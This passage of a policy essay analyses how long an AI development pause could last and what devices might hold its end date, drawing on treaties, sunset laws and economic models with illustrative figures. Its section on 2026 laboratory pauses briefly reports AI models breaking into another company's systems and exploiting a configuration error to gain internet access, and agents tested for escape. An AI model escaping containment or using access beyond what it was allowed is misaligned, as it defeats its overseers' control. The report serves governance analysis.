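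Barnett compares an AI ban to efforts against tax havens. Governments generally agree that they would benefit from a high minimum tax on capital, but a country can still attract investment by undercutting the others. Breaking an AI ban could be far more profitable, and he suggests that a country that did so might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

A ban would also become harder to enforce as AI became cheaper to build. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so a ban that raised hardware costs by 1,000 per cent might delay developers by only about a decade. He also cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that better algorithms halved the computation needed for computer vision every nine months. If that pace applied to advanced AI for ten years, developers would need about one ten-thousandth as much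 computation as at the start. A strict ban would slow some of this progress, but an 80-year pause would have to withstand much more of it than a two-year pause.

Cheaper computing makes it easier to cheat on a pause, which tends to end it. But it also increases the possible jump in capabilities when the pause ends, which gives cautious governments a reason to extend it.

Forgone benefits add to the pressure to end the pause. At first, these benefits are mostly forecasts, and nobody can identify the patients whom a future AI system would have saved. If another country leaves the pause and begins curing diseases, voters can see what they are missing. The pressure would then come partly from new evidence of AI's benefits and partly from impatience to have them.

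Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because of such benefits. According to Ortutay, he also fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Laboratory pauses in 2026

The pauses at AI laboratories in 2026 were far too short for turnover to affect them. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It restarted the largest run on 28 August. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research".

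In September, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company again paused training of its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the groups said in October they had not verified the company's repairs to those vulnerabilities.

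No specific incident prompted Anthropic's delay. On 30 November, the company announced that it had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei said the company would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. The delay was still in force in early December. Anthropic delayed training even though, nine months earlier, it had dropped its promise to pause, so a company's formal commitments may be a poor guide to what it will do.

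| Schedule | Time until it ended or changed | People born in that time | Same leader throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.05% of the world | Yes |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | 0.2% of the world | Yes, so far |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | 29 months | 4% of the world | Yes |
| Sweden's nuclear phase-out | 30 years | About a third of Swedes | No |
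| US halt to nuclear tests | 34 years, still in force | About two-fifths of Americans | No |

Leaders usually change much faster than populations. Sweden had six prime ministers between the 1980 referendum and the 2010 vote, and a 42-year AI treaty would outlast at least five American presidents. A new president could try to end the pause within days of taking office, while births and deaths only gradually change the date that is best on the existing-people view. In a pause of a few years, a change of leader, a rival's progress or a security failure is therefore much more likely than generational turnover to change when the pause ends. Turnover could matter more over several decades, but the pause would first have to survive many changes of government.

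## How the expectation of later changes affects the first agreement

People negotiating a long pause can foresee some of the pressure on later reviewers to shorten or extend it. What they expect the reviewers to do affects whether they will sign an agreement and which one.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Pettigrew describes a man called Fernando, whose pension scheme offers him a binding option to give a tenth of his pension to charity once he retires. Fernando likes the idea now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

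If Fernando is naive, he sees no need to bind himself, because he assumes he will still want to give to charity. He retires, and his children get the money. If he is sophisticated, he predicts this, so he accepts the binding offer or gives to charity now. If he is resolute, he needs no binding offer. He gives the money after he retires because that was his plan, even though he would choose differently if he were deciding afresh.

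The first two approaches come from Strotz (1955–56), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagines someone who makes the best spending plan he can and reconsiders it later. If this person doesn't see that his preferences will shift, he follows only the start of each plan before replacing it, and typically overspends. If he does see it, he can restrict his later choices. Strotz took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, though taking it sooner would have earned him interest. Someone who can't restrict his later choices can still choose the best plan that he would actually follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning. Strotz thought people seldom bind themselves because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open.

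The philosopher Edward McClennen defends resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person makes her present choice fit the plan she made earlier, whereas a sophisticated person avoids plans she foresees she won't carry out. McClennen argues on practical grounds that a resolute person can complete plans that a sophisticated one has to give up, and can do so without spending resources to bind herself. Critics object that resolute choice requires her to take an option she considers worse at the time.

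### When the later chooser is another generation

Strotz also considered a family of brothers in which the oldest controls the income from an estate, and everyone knows that the oldest living brother will die each year. Each head of the family cares about all his brothers but weighs their interests differently from the next head. He can therefore put the money in a trust that nobody can revoke, or give extra to his favourites now, before a brother who favours them less takes control.

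In *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, Phelps and Pollak (1968) studied a society with this problem. Each generation decides how much wealth to consume and how much to leave, but it can't control what its successors do with their inheritance. It may care about all later generations and still favour itself over the next one more strongly than it favours the next over the one after that.

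An example with invented figures shows the result. Suppose a generation values its own consumption c₀ and that of its successors as

log c₀ + 0.5 × (0.9 log c₁ + 0.9² log c₂ + …)

Each generation then leaves 82 per cent of the wealth it inherits. It would prefer that it and all its successors left 89 per cent, but it would still leave only 82 per cent even if it knew its successors would leave 89. In this example, naive and sophisticated generations save the same amount, so foresight doesn't help unless a generation can bind its successors.

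Foresight may not help the signers of a pause either. In the worked example with age-dependent death rates, naive signers who hold the existing-people view write year 23.5 into the treaty and expect the launch then. Sophisticated signers expect the reviewers to wait until year 28.2, but they can't prevent the delay unless they can bind the reviewers or act before them.

If the reviewers were resolute, they would launch in year 23.5. However, McClennen's argument is about a person who does better by sticking to her own plans, and a 20-year-old reviewer played no part in making this plan. Surviving signers can be resolute in his sense, but they may no longer control the decision, so the signers can't rely on resolution alone.

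### How foresight can prevent a compromise

Bostrom says a pause could backfire if a brief moratorium becomes a permanent ban, which is one of several risks he lists. An illustration shows how fear of this could prevent an agreement. It is based on his simplest timing model, but he does not make the calculation himself.

Suppose the launch risk is 50 per cent today and falls by 10 per cent a year. An immediate launch gives existing people 700 expected years of life each. The best pause for them lasts 9.4 years and gives about 910, while a pause that never ends gives 40. If q is the chance that the pause becomes permanent, they should accept it only if

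(1 − q) × 910 + q × 40 > 700

This holds if q is below about 24 per cent. The tolerable chance depends heavily on how much a pause would achieve.

| Initial launch risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best pause | Expected years with an immediate launch | Expected years with the best pause | Tolerable chance of a permanent pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 280 | 818 | 69% |
| 80% | 3% | 19.8 years | 280 | 495 | 47% |
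| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 700 | 910 | 24% |
| 50% | 3% | 4.4 years | 700 | 710 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 1,120 | 1,121 | 0.08% |

With an initial risk of 20 per cent, existing people gain less than one expected year from the best pause, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the pause becomes permanent would outweigh that gain. If they were certain that any pause would be permanent, they would do better to launch immediately as long as the risk was below 97 per cent.

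Suppose the two sides consider a 20-year pause when the launch risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Existing people would get about 813 expected years, less than with their favourite pause but more than with an immediate launch. For longtermists, the launch risk would fall to 6 per cent. Both sides therefore prefer this compromise to launching now. But existing people will refuse it if they think there is more than a 15 per cent chance that the pause will never end. If they then launch at once, longtermists face the 50 per cent risk, even though they too may have wanted the pause to end on time.

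This assumes that the only alternative is an immediate launch. If existing people could run their own pause and end it whenever they liked, they would choose 9.4 years and would not need the treaty. The 24 per cent figure also depends on the death rate. If people died during the 9.4 years at close to the present rate of 0.8 per cent a year, waiting would do less harm and the tolerable chance would rise to about 36 per cent. A pause that overran would also do less harm than a permanent one, so existing people could accept a 41 per cent chance that a 20-year pause would last 40 years.

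Turnover alone gives them little reason to expect a permanent pause, since the drift in the worked example stops in year 28.2. Their fear of one must be based mainly on other causes, such as officials who always have their own reasons to wait, or safety standards that nobody can meet. Barnett's estimate for an indefinite pause doesn't directly show how likely a permanent pause is, because a pause with no predictable end need not be permanent.

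### Why longtermists may refuse concessions

Longtermists have the opposite worry, that they may make concessions in return for a long pause and then see a later government end it early. Suppose the launch risk is the same as before and the parties have settled on a pause of 9.4 years. Existing people offer to extend it to 20 years if developers may keep building more capable systems without deploying them. A full 20-year pause would raise the chance of a successful launch from 81 to 94 per cent, but suppose the concession also adds five percentage points to the launch risk, whenever the launch happens.

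If longtermists are certain that the pause will last, they gain about eight percentage points overall. If they are certain that the next generation will launch in year 9.4 anyway, they lose five points. They should refuse if they think the chance of this early launch is above about 60 per cent.

They could instead demand controls that are hard to undo, such as dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, but these can make existing people more afraid that the pause will never end. If dismantling the factories raised the chance of a permanent pause from 5 to 25 per cent, existing people would reject the 20-year treaty, even though the controls were meant only to keep it in force until year 20. So a measure that makes an early launch less likely helps the negotiations only if it still allows the launch in year 20.

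### Launching early to forestall successors

The present generation could also launch before its successors can decide. Strotz's head of the family does something similar when he favours certain brothers while he still controls the money. In Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2014), *Second-best national saving and growth with intergenerational disagreement*, each government knows that its successors' investment will depend on their income, so it chooses its own investment partly to influence theirs. Those successors can still change course, but nobody can reverse a launch.

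The incentive to do this depends on how long the successors would wait. Suppose the original cohort in the worked example expects to lose control in year 20 and knows that the new decision-makers will postpone the launch until year 28.2. Launching in year 20 gives each member about two more expected years of life, measured from the signing. But for this very small gain, they raise the risk of extinction from 34 to 44 per cent. If they expected to lose control before about year 19, they would do better to let their successors wait.

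The incentive is much stronger if the cohort expects decades of postponement. In the earlier example, where a new 45-year-old always takes over, nobody launches until about year 81. The original cohort would then get about 176 expected years each, compared with 280 from an immediate launch with an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone. People who considered only themselves would therefore prefer the immediate launch to handing the decision to these successors, although they would do better still by launching somewhat later, while they were in control.

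### Rules, discretion and the floodplain

Economists usually trace the case for binding governments to Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of the paper's examples, the best outcome is for nobody to build houses on a floodplain, but if people do build there, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. A government that uses discretion, choosing the best policy for the situation it faces, will then pay for that protection. People foresee this, so they build. A law against building there would have prevented both the houses and the expense.

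In *“Rules vs. Discretion” After Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) explains why this result was surprising. Citizens with conflicting goals will obviously have complaints about their government, but Kydland and Prescott showed that the problem can arise even when all households are identical, because people act on what they expect the government to do.

The floodplain problem arises because people build there in the hope that the government will protect them, and it would disappear if nobody anticipated government policy. A pause drifts because children are born during it, and reviewers who count them prefer a later date. This would happen even if nobody anticipated the outcome of a review.

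The difference also weakens the argument for a binding rule. When households are identical, a ban on floodplain building can leave all of them better off. But compared with waiting until year 28.2, a rule that fixes the launch in year 23.5 gives members of the original cohort about seven more expected years each and leaves people born since the signing with about 37 fewer each. Gonzalez and colleagues find a similar conflict in national saving, where a government may favour commitments that help the present generation at the expense of later ones.

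A pause could still create its own version of the floodplain problem. Suppose a government announces a 20-year halt, but companies expect it to end early, so they fill new data centres with chips. The chips make the halt more expensive to maintain and easier to evade, so the government ends it early. If the companies had believed the announcement, they wouldn't have bought the chips. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies directly to this part of the problem, because the companies' expectations help bring about the early end.

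A rule can take new evidence into account. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes some rules that require the same action in all circumstances and others that specify in advance how policy will respond to different circumstances. A pause could therefore end on a fixed date unless the systems failed a specified safety test. This would address Strotz's concern about giving up options, but existing people would have reason to believe in the end date only if a safe system could pass the test.

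### How a credible end date makes room for a longer pause

Existing people can compromise more if they believe that a pause will end when the treaty says it will. In the illustration with a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the longest pause they would accept instead of an immediate launch depends on the chance that the pause never ends.

| Chance that the pause never ends | Longest acceptable pause | Launch risk at the end |
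|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.8 years | 3% |
| 10% | 22.8 years | 5% |
| 20% | 16 years | 9% |
| 24.1% | 9.4 years | 19% |

A firm end date can serve longtermists even though it limits how long the pause can last, because existing people may accept a longer pause if they trust it to end. If nobody can give them such a date, and they put the chance of a permanent pause at 20 per cent, they will accept at most 16 years. A date they fully believe in could persuade them to wait almost 12 years longer, reducing the launch risk from 9 to 3 per cent.

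## Devices for keeping an agreed schedule

An end date is credible only if later governments can't easily change it. The parties to a pause need commitment devices, which are arrangements made now to prevent or deter later departures from the plan. The year-42 treaty from the worked example would face pressure from existing people who want an earlier launch and from officials who keep postponing it. A device that resists one of these pressures often increases the other.

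### Default rules

A default rule determines what happens if nobody acts. Automatic expiry guards against extension by ending the limits on AI in year 42 unless legislators renew them. Automatic continuation guards against an early end by keeping the limits in place until legislators lift them. Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that an expiry date moves the burden of winning a vote from a law's opponents to its supporters. The legislature can still change the rule, so the only protection is the difficulty of passing a new law.

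Temporary laws have a mixed record of expiring. The American ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004, ten years after it began, because Congress did not renew it. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an end date of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept renewing another, which let the FBI demand business records, until that power lapsed in 2020 because the two chambers failed to agree. Britain's temporary anti-terrorism act of 1974 was renewed and rewritten until a permanent law replaced it in 2001. The American halt on nuclear tests, meant to last nine months, is still in force.

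Those are famous cases, so they don't show how often expiry works. Broader evidence comes from the "sunset" laws that 36 American states passed from 1976 onwards, under which public agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990) found that about a third of these states had since repealed or suspended the system. Texas kept it, and in more than four decades its legislature has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged or moved about 50 more, though most agencies survive their reviews.

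An expiry date works best when people who want the law to end can block its renewal. In the worked example, nearly all adults would want it to end in year 42, because only people under about 17 would then live longer, on average, if the launch came later. Automatic expiry should therefore hold if voters control the decision and care mainly about their own survival, but it is weaker if officials can renew the law without a vote.

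### Voting thresholds

A treaty can require more than a simple majority to change its date. This protects whichever outcome is the default, so requiring a three-quarters majority to end a pause makes an early launch harder, while requiring one to renew the pause makes an extension harder.

The worked example gives some idea of how high the threshold would have to be. Suppose everyone votes either to launch at once or to keep the year-42 treaty, whichever gives them more expected years of life.

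| Year of the vote | Age above which launching at once is better | Share of the population above that age | Share of adults above that age | Average gain from launching at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 27 | 36 | 49% | 67% | 59 years |
| Year 30 | 33 | 53% | 73% | 57 years |
| Year 35 | 26 | 61% | 84% | 41 years |
| Year 40 | 20 | 70% | 97% | 13 years |

Requiring a three-quarters vote for an early launch would narrowly save the treaty in year 30 but not in year 35. Support for an early launch keeps growing even as the average gain from it shrinks, because most adults would lose more from even a short wait than they would gain from the small remaining fall in risk. A fixed threshold therefore gives the least protection near the end of the agreed wait. Letting children vote, or parents vote for them, would make the treaty much safer, since most of the people who gain by waiting are too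 young to vote.

Most real voters would also consider their children and people not yet born, so these shares probably overstate support for breaking the treaty. Also, under international agreements, governments usually hold the votes rather than individuals.

### Review dates and the Antarctic mining ban

The Madrid Protocol of 1991 bans mining in Antarctica. The ban has no end date, though people often describe it as expiring in 2048. Until then, the states with voting rights over Antarctica can change the protocol only if they all agree. After 2048, any one of them can call a review conference, where a majority of the protocol's members can adopt a change if that majority includes three-quarters of the states that had voting rights in 1991. The change takes effect only after three-quarters of the current voting states have ratified it, including all of the 1991 group. The mining ban also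 stays in place until binding rules for mining are in force.

This strongly protects against an early end and leaves indefinite extension as the default. The one gap is that if a change the conference has adopted doesn't take effect within three years, any member may give notice and leave two years later.

The 1991 states keep their veto no matter how many new states join. An AI treaty could give its original signatories the same power, but this would not keep the same interests represented, because governments answer to the citizens alive at the time. By 2048, most of the people who elected the governments of 1991 will have died. The ban has also faced little pressure so far, since nobody has yet had a good commercial reason to mine in Antarctica.

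### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but West Germany, Italy and others were unwilling to renounce nuclear weapons forever before they saw how the bargain worked. The compromise was a first term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide, by a majority of the members, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

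In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, without a formal vote. In return, the nuclear powers accepted a stronger review process and the goal of completing a test-ban treaty by 1996. The states that had feared a permanent commitment in 1968 accepted one a generation later. The review date had kept the treaty from ending early but did not prevent its extension.

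Barbara Koremenos explains the fixed first term as a way to learn. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), she models governments that don't know how an agreement will divide its benefits. They sign for a limited period, observe the results, and then renegotiate once. The first term should be longer when the early results are hard to interpret. Her main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on her account its members agreed to make it permanent in 1995 because they had seen that it served them.

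Her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016) extends the work to a random sample of 234 agreements. Governments often put a time limit on economic agreements, where the gains may shift unexpectedly, but rarely on human-rights agreements. This supports the view that negotiators use time limits to handle uncertainty. It is weak evidence about turnover, because governments would ask for a review whether they expected to learn something or expected their population to change.

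### Notice before leaving

Many treaties let a member leave after a period of notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that threaten the country's supreme interests. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In December 2001, the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which dated from 1972 and had no end date. Because each state can leave on its own judgement, a notice period can delay an early end but can't prevent one, and it doesn't prevent an extension.

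Requiring a few months' notice before a state withdraws from an AI pause would help only if building and deploying a banned system took longer than the notice period. A state that had secretly prepared could launch soon after the notice expired. Signers could make leaving less useful by keeping some duties in force after withdrawal, as investment treaties do. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, but the treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves. An oil company sued Italy in 2017, and in 2022 arbitrators awarded it about 190 million euros, though a later panel annulled the award. A similar clause could bind a departing state to the limits on AI for another ten years. Other states would need a way to enforce it, such as control over the supply of chips.

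### Delegating the decision

Governments give central banks control over interest rates partly because elected politicians are tempted to favour short-term growth over stable prices. Members of the US Federal Reserve Board serve 14-year terms, and one term ends every two years. A president who serves four years therefore fills only two of the seven seats unless members leave early, as they often do. An AI launch board could also have long, staggered terms, along with a fixed mandate that sets out when it should approve a launch.

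Staggered terms slow the effect of a change of leader. They do much less about turnover, since the whole board changes every 14 years, three times before year 42. The board's mandate matters more. In the worked example, a board told to choose the best date for everyone alive would launch in year 28, while one told to launch when the risk reaches 22 per cent would wait until year 42, regardless of who sat on it or who had been born.

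A mandate of this kind guards against both early launch and extension if safety work continues as expected. If progress stopped at 25 per cent, the board would never approve a launch, so the parties would need to decide in advance what happens then. A board with broad discretion could keep postponing the launch, as Bostrom fears.

Evidence from central banks is encouraging but indirect. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993) found that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no sign of weaker growth or higher unemployment. The economist Adam Posen objected that a powerful financial industry that dislikes inflation could produce both the independence and the stable prices. If he is right, a launch board would last only as long as some powerful group supported it.

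Removing the board's independence is also easier in some places than in others. Congress can rewrite the Federal Reserve's mandate with an ordinary law, while changing the European Central Bank's mandate takes a treaty amendment that every member state has to ratify. A central bank that sets interest rates badly can correct them at its next meeting, and the public can judge it by its record. An AI launch board would have a single irreversible decision to make and no record of launches for the public to judge.

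### Chip licences

The devices described so far rely on people obeying a law. Some researchers have proposed building limits into the chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) describes security features that would prevent an AI chip from running without a valid licence. In one design, a regulator signs a digital licence for a certain amount of computation, and the chip slows down or stops after using it up.

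If licences lapse unless the regulator renews them, inaction prolongs the pause. A war, a budget dispute or a board with empty seats could stop AI development without anyone deciding to. Chips with limits that lift in year 42 would instead end the pause by default, even if safety research had failed by then. The choice between the two designs therefore matters most when institutions stop working, which is fairly likely at some point in 42 years.

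Whoever holds the regulator's signing keys can undo either kind of limit, and a chip's owner may eventually break it. If the limit lifts on a date, the owner might also tamper with the chip's clock. Most chips would wear out or become obsolete long before year 42, so the limits the signers built into chips in year 0 would not be enough. Each new generation of chips would need the same limits, and whoever controlled the factories could leave them out.

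No government has used such chips to hold a pause, but export controls show how a licensing system can loosen. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. The officials running the system had changed what it allowed within a few years of its creation. Members of Congress responded by proposing to write restrictions into law, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

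### Benefits that arrive in stages

Another approach is to make staying in the agreement worthwhile at every date, as in Petrosyan's solution for cooperative differential games, which he first proposed in 1977. Let v(t) be what a party would get from the rest of the agreement if everyone renegotiated at time t. Petrosyan pays the party at the rate

β(t) = −dv/dt

The payments still to come after time t then add up to v(t), so renegotiation would give the party exactly what it already expects. (This version leaves out discounting.)

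Suppose an agreement is worth 60 units to Ada and 40 to Bertha. If they renegotiated halfway through, Ada would get 20 units from the remaining half and Bertha 25. Petrosyan's method therefore gives Ada 40 units and Bertha 15 in the first half, which leaves 20 for Ada and 25 for Bertha in the second. Neither can then get more by renegotiating at the halfway point. The method guards against both ending the agreement early and extending it, as long as everything goes to plan and the same parties are present throughout. The evidence for it is a mathematical proof. The method requires benefits that the parties can divide and deliver at chosen times.

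A launch can't provide such payments because nearly all its benefits arrive afterwards. Some of AI's benefits, above all in medicine, might still arrive during a pause. Casar, a sponsor of an American bill to pause advanced AI, spoke of possible "medical breakthroughs" and said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

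In the worked example, waiting starts to make existing people worse off in year 28. To keep each further year of waiting from making them worse off, medicine would have to lower the average death rate as the launch risk falls.

| Date | Launch risk | Death rate at which another year's wait costs existing people nothing | Reduction from the rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 28 | 34% | 16.7 per thousand | None |
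| Year 30 | 32% | 15.4 per thousand | 7% |
| Year 35 | 28% | 12.6 per thousand | 25% |
| Year 40 | 24% | 10.4 per thousand | 38% |
| Year 42 | 22% | 9.7 per thousand | 42% |

Existing people would then have no reason to break the treaty before year 42. Medical improvements would have to continue, because each year of waiting reduces risk by less than the year before. A single large enough breakthrough in year 28 would also work, but people would then want to wait beyond year 42. Staged medicine therefore protects the treaty from ending early but adds to the pressure to extend it. It would be hard to reverse, because no government would want to withdraw an effective treatment.

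This differs from Petrosyan's method in that patients would keep their medicine after a breach, whereas his payments stop if a party leaves. It sustains the pause by making the wait less deadly, equally for people born before and after the signing. The main danger is that developing the medicine may require AI systems capable enough to add to the risk.

### Investments that change later choices

The economist Bård Harstad generalises this idea in *Technology and Time Inconsistency* (2020). He considers policymakers who expect their later selves or successors to give the future too little weight. They can't bind those successors, but they can develop technology that makes the choice they favour more attractive later. A government that fears its successors will neglect the climate has an extra reason to invest in clean energy now, because even a successor who cares little about it may build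 solar plants if they are cheap. The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 85 per cent between 2010 and 2020, partly because governments had subsidised earlier plants.

Faster safety research is the closest equivalent for a pause. If safety work in the worked example cut the risk by 10 per cent a year instead of 3, the signers who hold the existing-people view would choose year 16, and the people alive at the time would wait until year 17.2. Turnover would then delay the launch by about 14 months instead of nearly five years.

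The effect on the bargain could be larger still. At the faster rate of progress, the risk would fall to 13 per cent, the floor that longtermists expect, in about year 17 instead of year 60. Existing people would also want to launch then, so the two sides would have almost nothing left to bargain over. If faster research also lowered the floor, longtermists would want to wait longer, and some disagreement would return.

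Later governments can stop funding safety research, but they can't make people forget what it has found. This gives the research an advantage over a law that the next legislature can repeal. But a government can't be sure that more money will speed up progress, and a plan that depends on faster progress may fail just when the parties need it. Other investments, such as stockpiling chips or dismantling chip factories, push later decisions in a less helpful direction.

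### Duration and ending clauses in AI proposals

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently. It would pause the development of other advanced AI only until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. After that, developers would need the department's approval before deploying a system.

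The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would last indefinitely, and members could withdraw after giving notice. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), a plan by campaigners at ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments build institutions to manage it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition that stays until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026).

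| Proposal | Length | What would end it | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Permanent | A new law | The ban continues |
| Sanders–Casar pause on advanced AI | No fixed date | A working department and safety rules | The pause continues |
| Draft international agreement | Unlimited | A decision by its members, or withdrawals | The limits continue |
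| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years | The end of the period, if later institutions are ready | Unclear |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No fixed date | Scientific consensus and public support | The prohibition continues |

Most of these proposals guard against an early end but don't prevent an extension. Sanders had already used the same default in March 2026, in the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would halt construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. If Congress deadlocked, the moratorium would continue without a vote.

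A change of president could affect the September pause more than generational turnover would. A president who wanted to end the pause could staff the department quickly and issue weak rules, while one who wanted to prolong it could leave posts empty. Generational turnover would matter more afterwards, when the department decided which systems to approve. A standard of "safe" does not specify whose risks and benefits count, so officials serving the people alive in year 20 might approve a different launch from officials serving the people alive in year 0.

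Other parts of the bill could loosen without a vote. The House version generally covers systems whose training uses at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and the head of the department would adjust this figure every year. If better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months, as in the estimate that Barnett cites, a developer could match such a system after three years with a sixteenth of the computation. The pause would therefore weaken if the department head didn't lower the figure, although leaving the department unstaffed would prolong it. The definition of superintelligence has already changed. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The version they introduced later that month covers systems that exceed human abilities across most domains,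 according to the press release that Orlando Advocate published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Small changes of wording like this could move a launch by years while the ban remained formally permanent.

In early November 2026, both versions of the bill were still in committee. Its sponsors had said it should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats then won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that the party's plans for AI were still unclear. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 if it doesn't pass before then, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump opposes such limits, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which Democrats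 don't have on their own.

Under the draft international agreement, members could keep the limits in place indefinitely, with each new generation finding its own reasons to wait, or a powerful member could withdraw. The agreement sets no date, however, so it avoids a promise that later reviewers would want to break.

In the worked example, the 20-year period in *A Narrow Path* would end before even existing people wanted a launch. Reviewers in year 20 who counted everyone then alive would prefer to launch in year 26.9, and longtermists would want to wait longer, so both sides would probably agree to an extension. Turnover would account for about half of the seven years that existing people would want to add, since the signers had already preferred year 23.5.

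Turnover would most directly affect the *Statement on Superintelligence*, because the public buy-in it requires means the support of whoever is alive when the question arises. In the worked example, 38 per cent of adults 40 years after the signing would have been born since then. They would have more to gain by waiting than their elders would, and might withhold their support for longer. Their doing so would not be strictly time-inconsistent, because the statement leaves the decision to later people from the start and makes no plan for them to abandon. The statement also gives existing people no assurance that the prohibition will ever end.

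### The cost of a firm schedule

A device strong enough to hold a schedule also blocks justified changes. Suppose that in year 20 of the year-42 treaty, researchers discover how to reduce the launch risk immediately to 13 per cent, and nobody expects further progress. If the treaty holds anyway, a third of the people alive in year 20 in the worked example will die before the launch, and the delay will not make the launch any safer.

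American legislators faced a version of this problem in 2025, when they considered a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Chris MacKenzie, of the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that new risks could appear within the decade while state lawmakers' "hands would be tied", as CBN's *'AI Is a Different Beast. It's Not Human'* reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed freeze. MacKenzie's objection applies equally to a fixed pause on AI, though the freeze would have limited regulators instead of developers.

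The parties could instead write a clause that lets reviewers consider new evidence but not changes in who is alive. In the formula for the risk threshold, a change in membership alters H, the average death rate of the people counted, while news about safety alters the launch risk or r, the rate at which that risk falls. The signers could write a forecast of H into the treaty, based on the original cohort and the life tables of year 0. Reviewers would then update the risk figures but keep the forecast of H. The treaty could also record how far the signers expected the risk to have fallen by each review, so that only a departure from that expectation would justify a new date.

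In the worked example, signers who count only existing people expect the launch risk to be 44 per cent in year 20. If the reviewers confirm this figure, the clause keeps the date at year 23.5. Without the clause, the reviewers would count the newcomers and move the date to year 26.9.

Suppose the reviewers also learn that safety work will cut the risk by 10 per cent a year from then on, instead of 3 per cent. This makes waiting more useful, so the clause moves the date to year 29.1. Reviewers who also counted the newcomers would choose year 30.6. Of the total change of 7.1 years, new evidence seems to account for 5.6 years and turnover for 1.5. But if the reviewers add the newcomers before the evidence, turnover accounts for 3.4 years and evidence for 3.7. Because the two causes interact, any division of the change between them depends on the order in which they are added.

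Some evidence also changes what the clause has frozen. A new treatment that halves deaths among the old, for example, would change H. The signers could let reviewers update the life tables while keeping the original cohort fixed. An unexpected fall in the birth rate is also new information, but it matters to the existing-people view only by changing who is alive, so it would have no effect under this clause.

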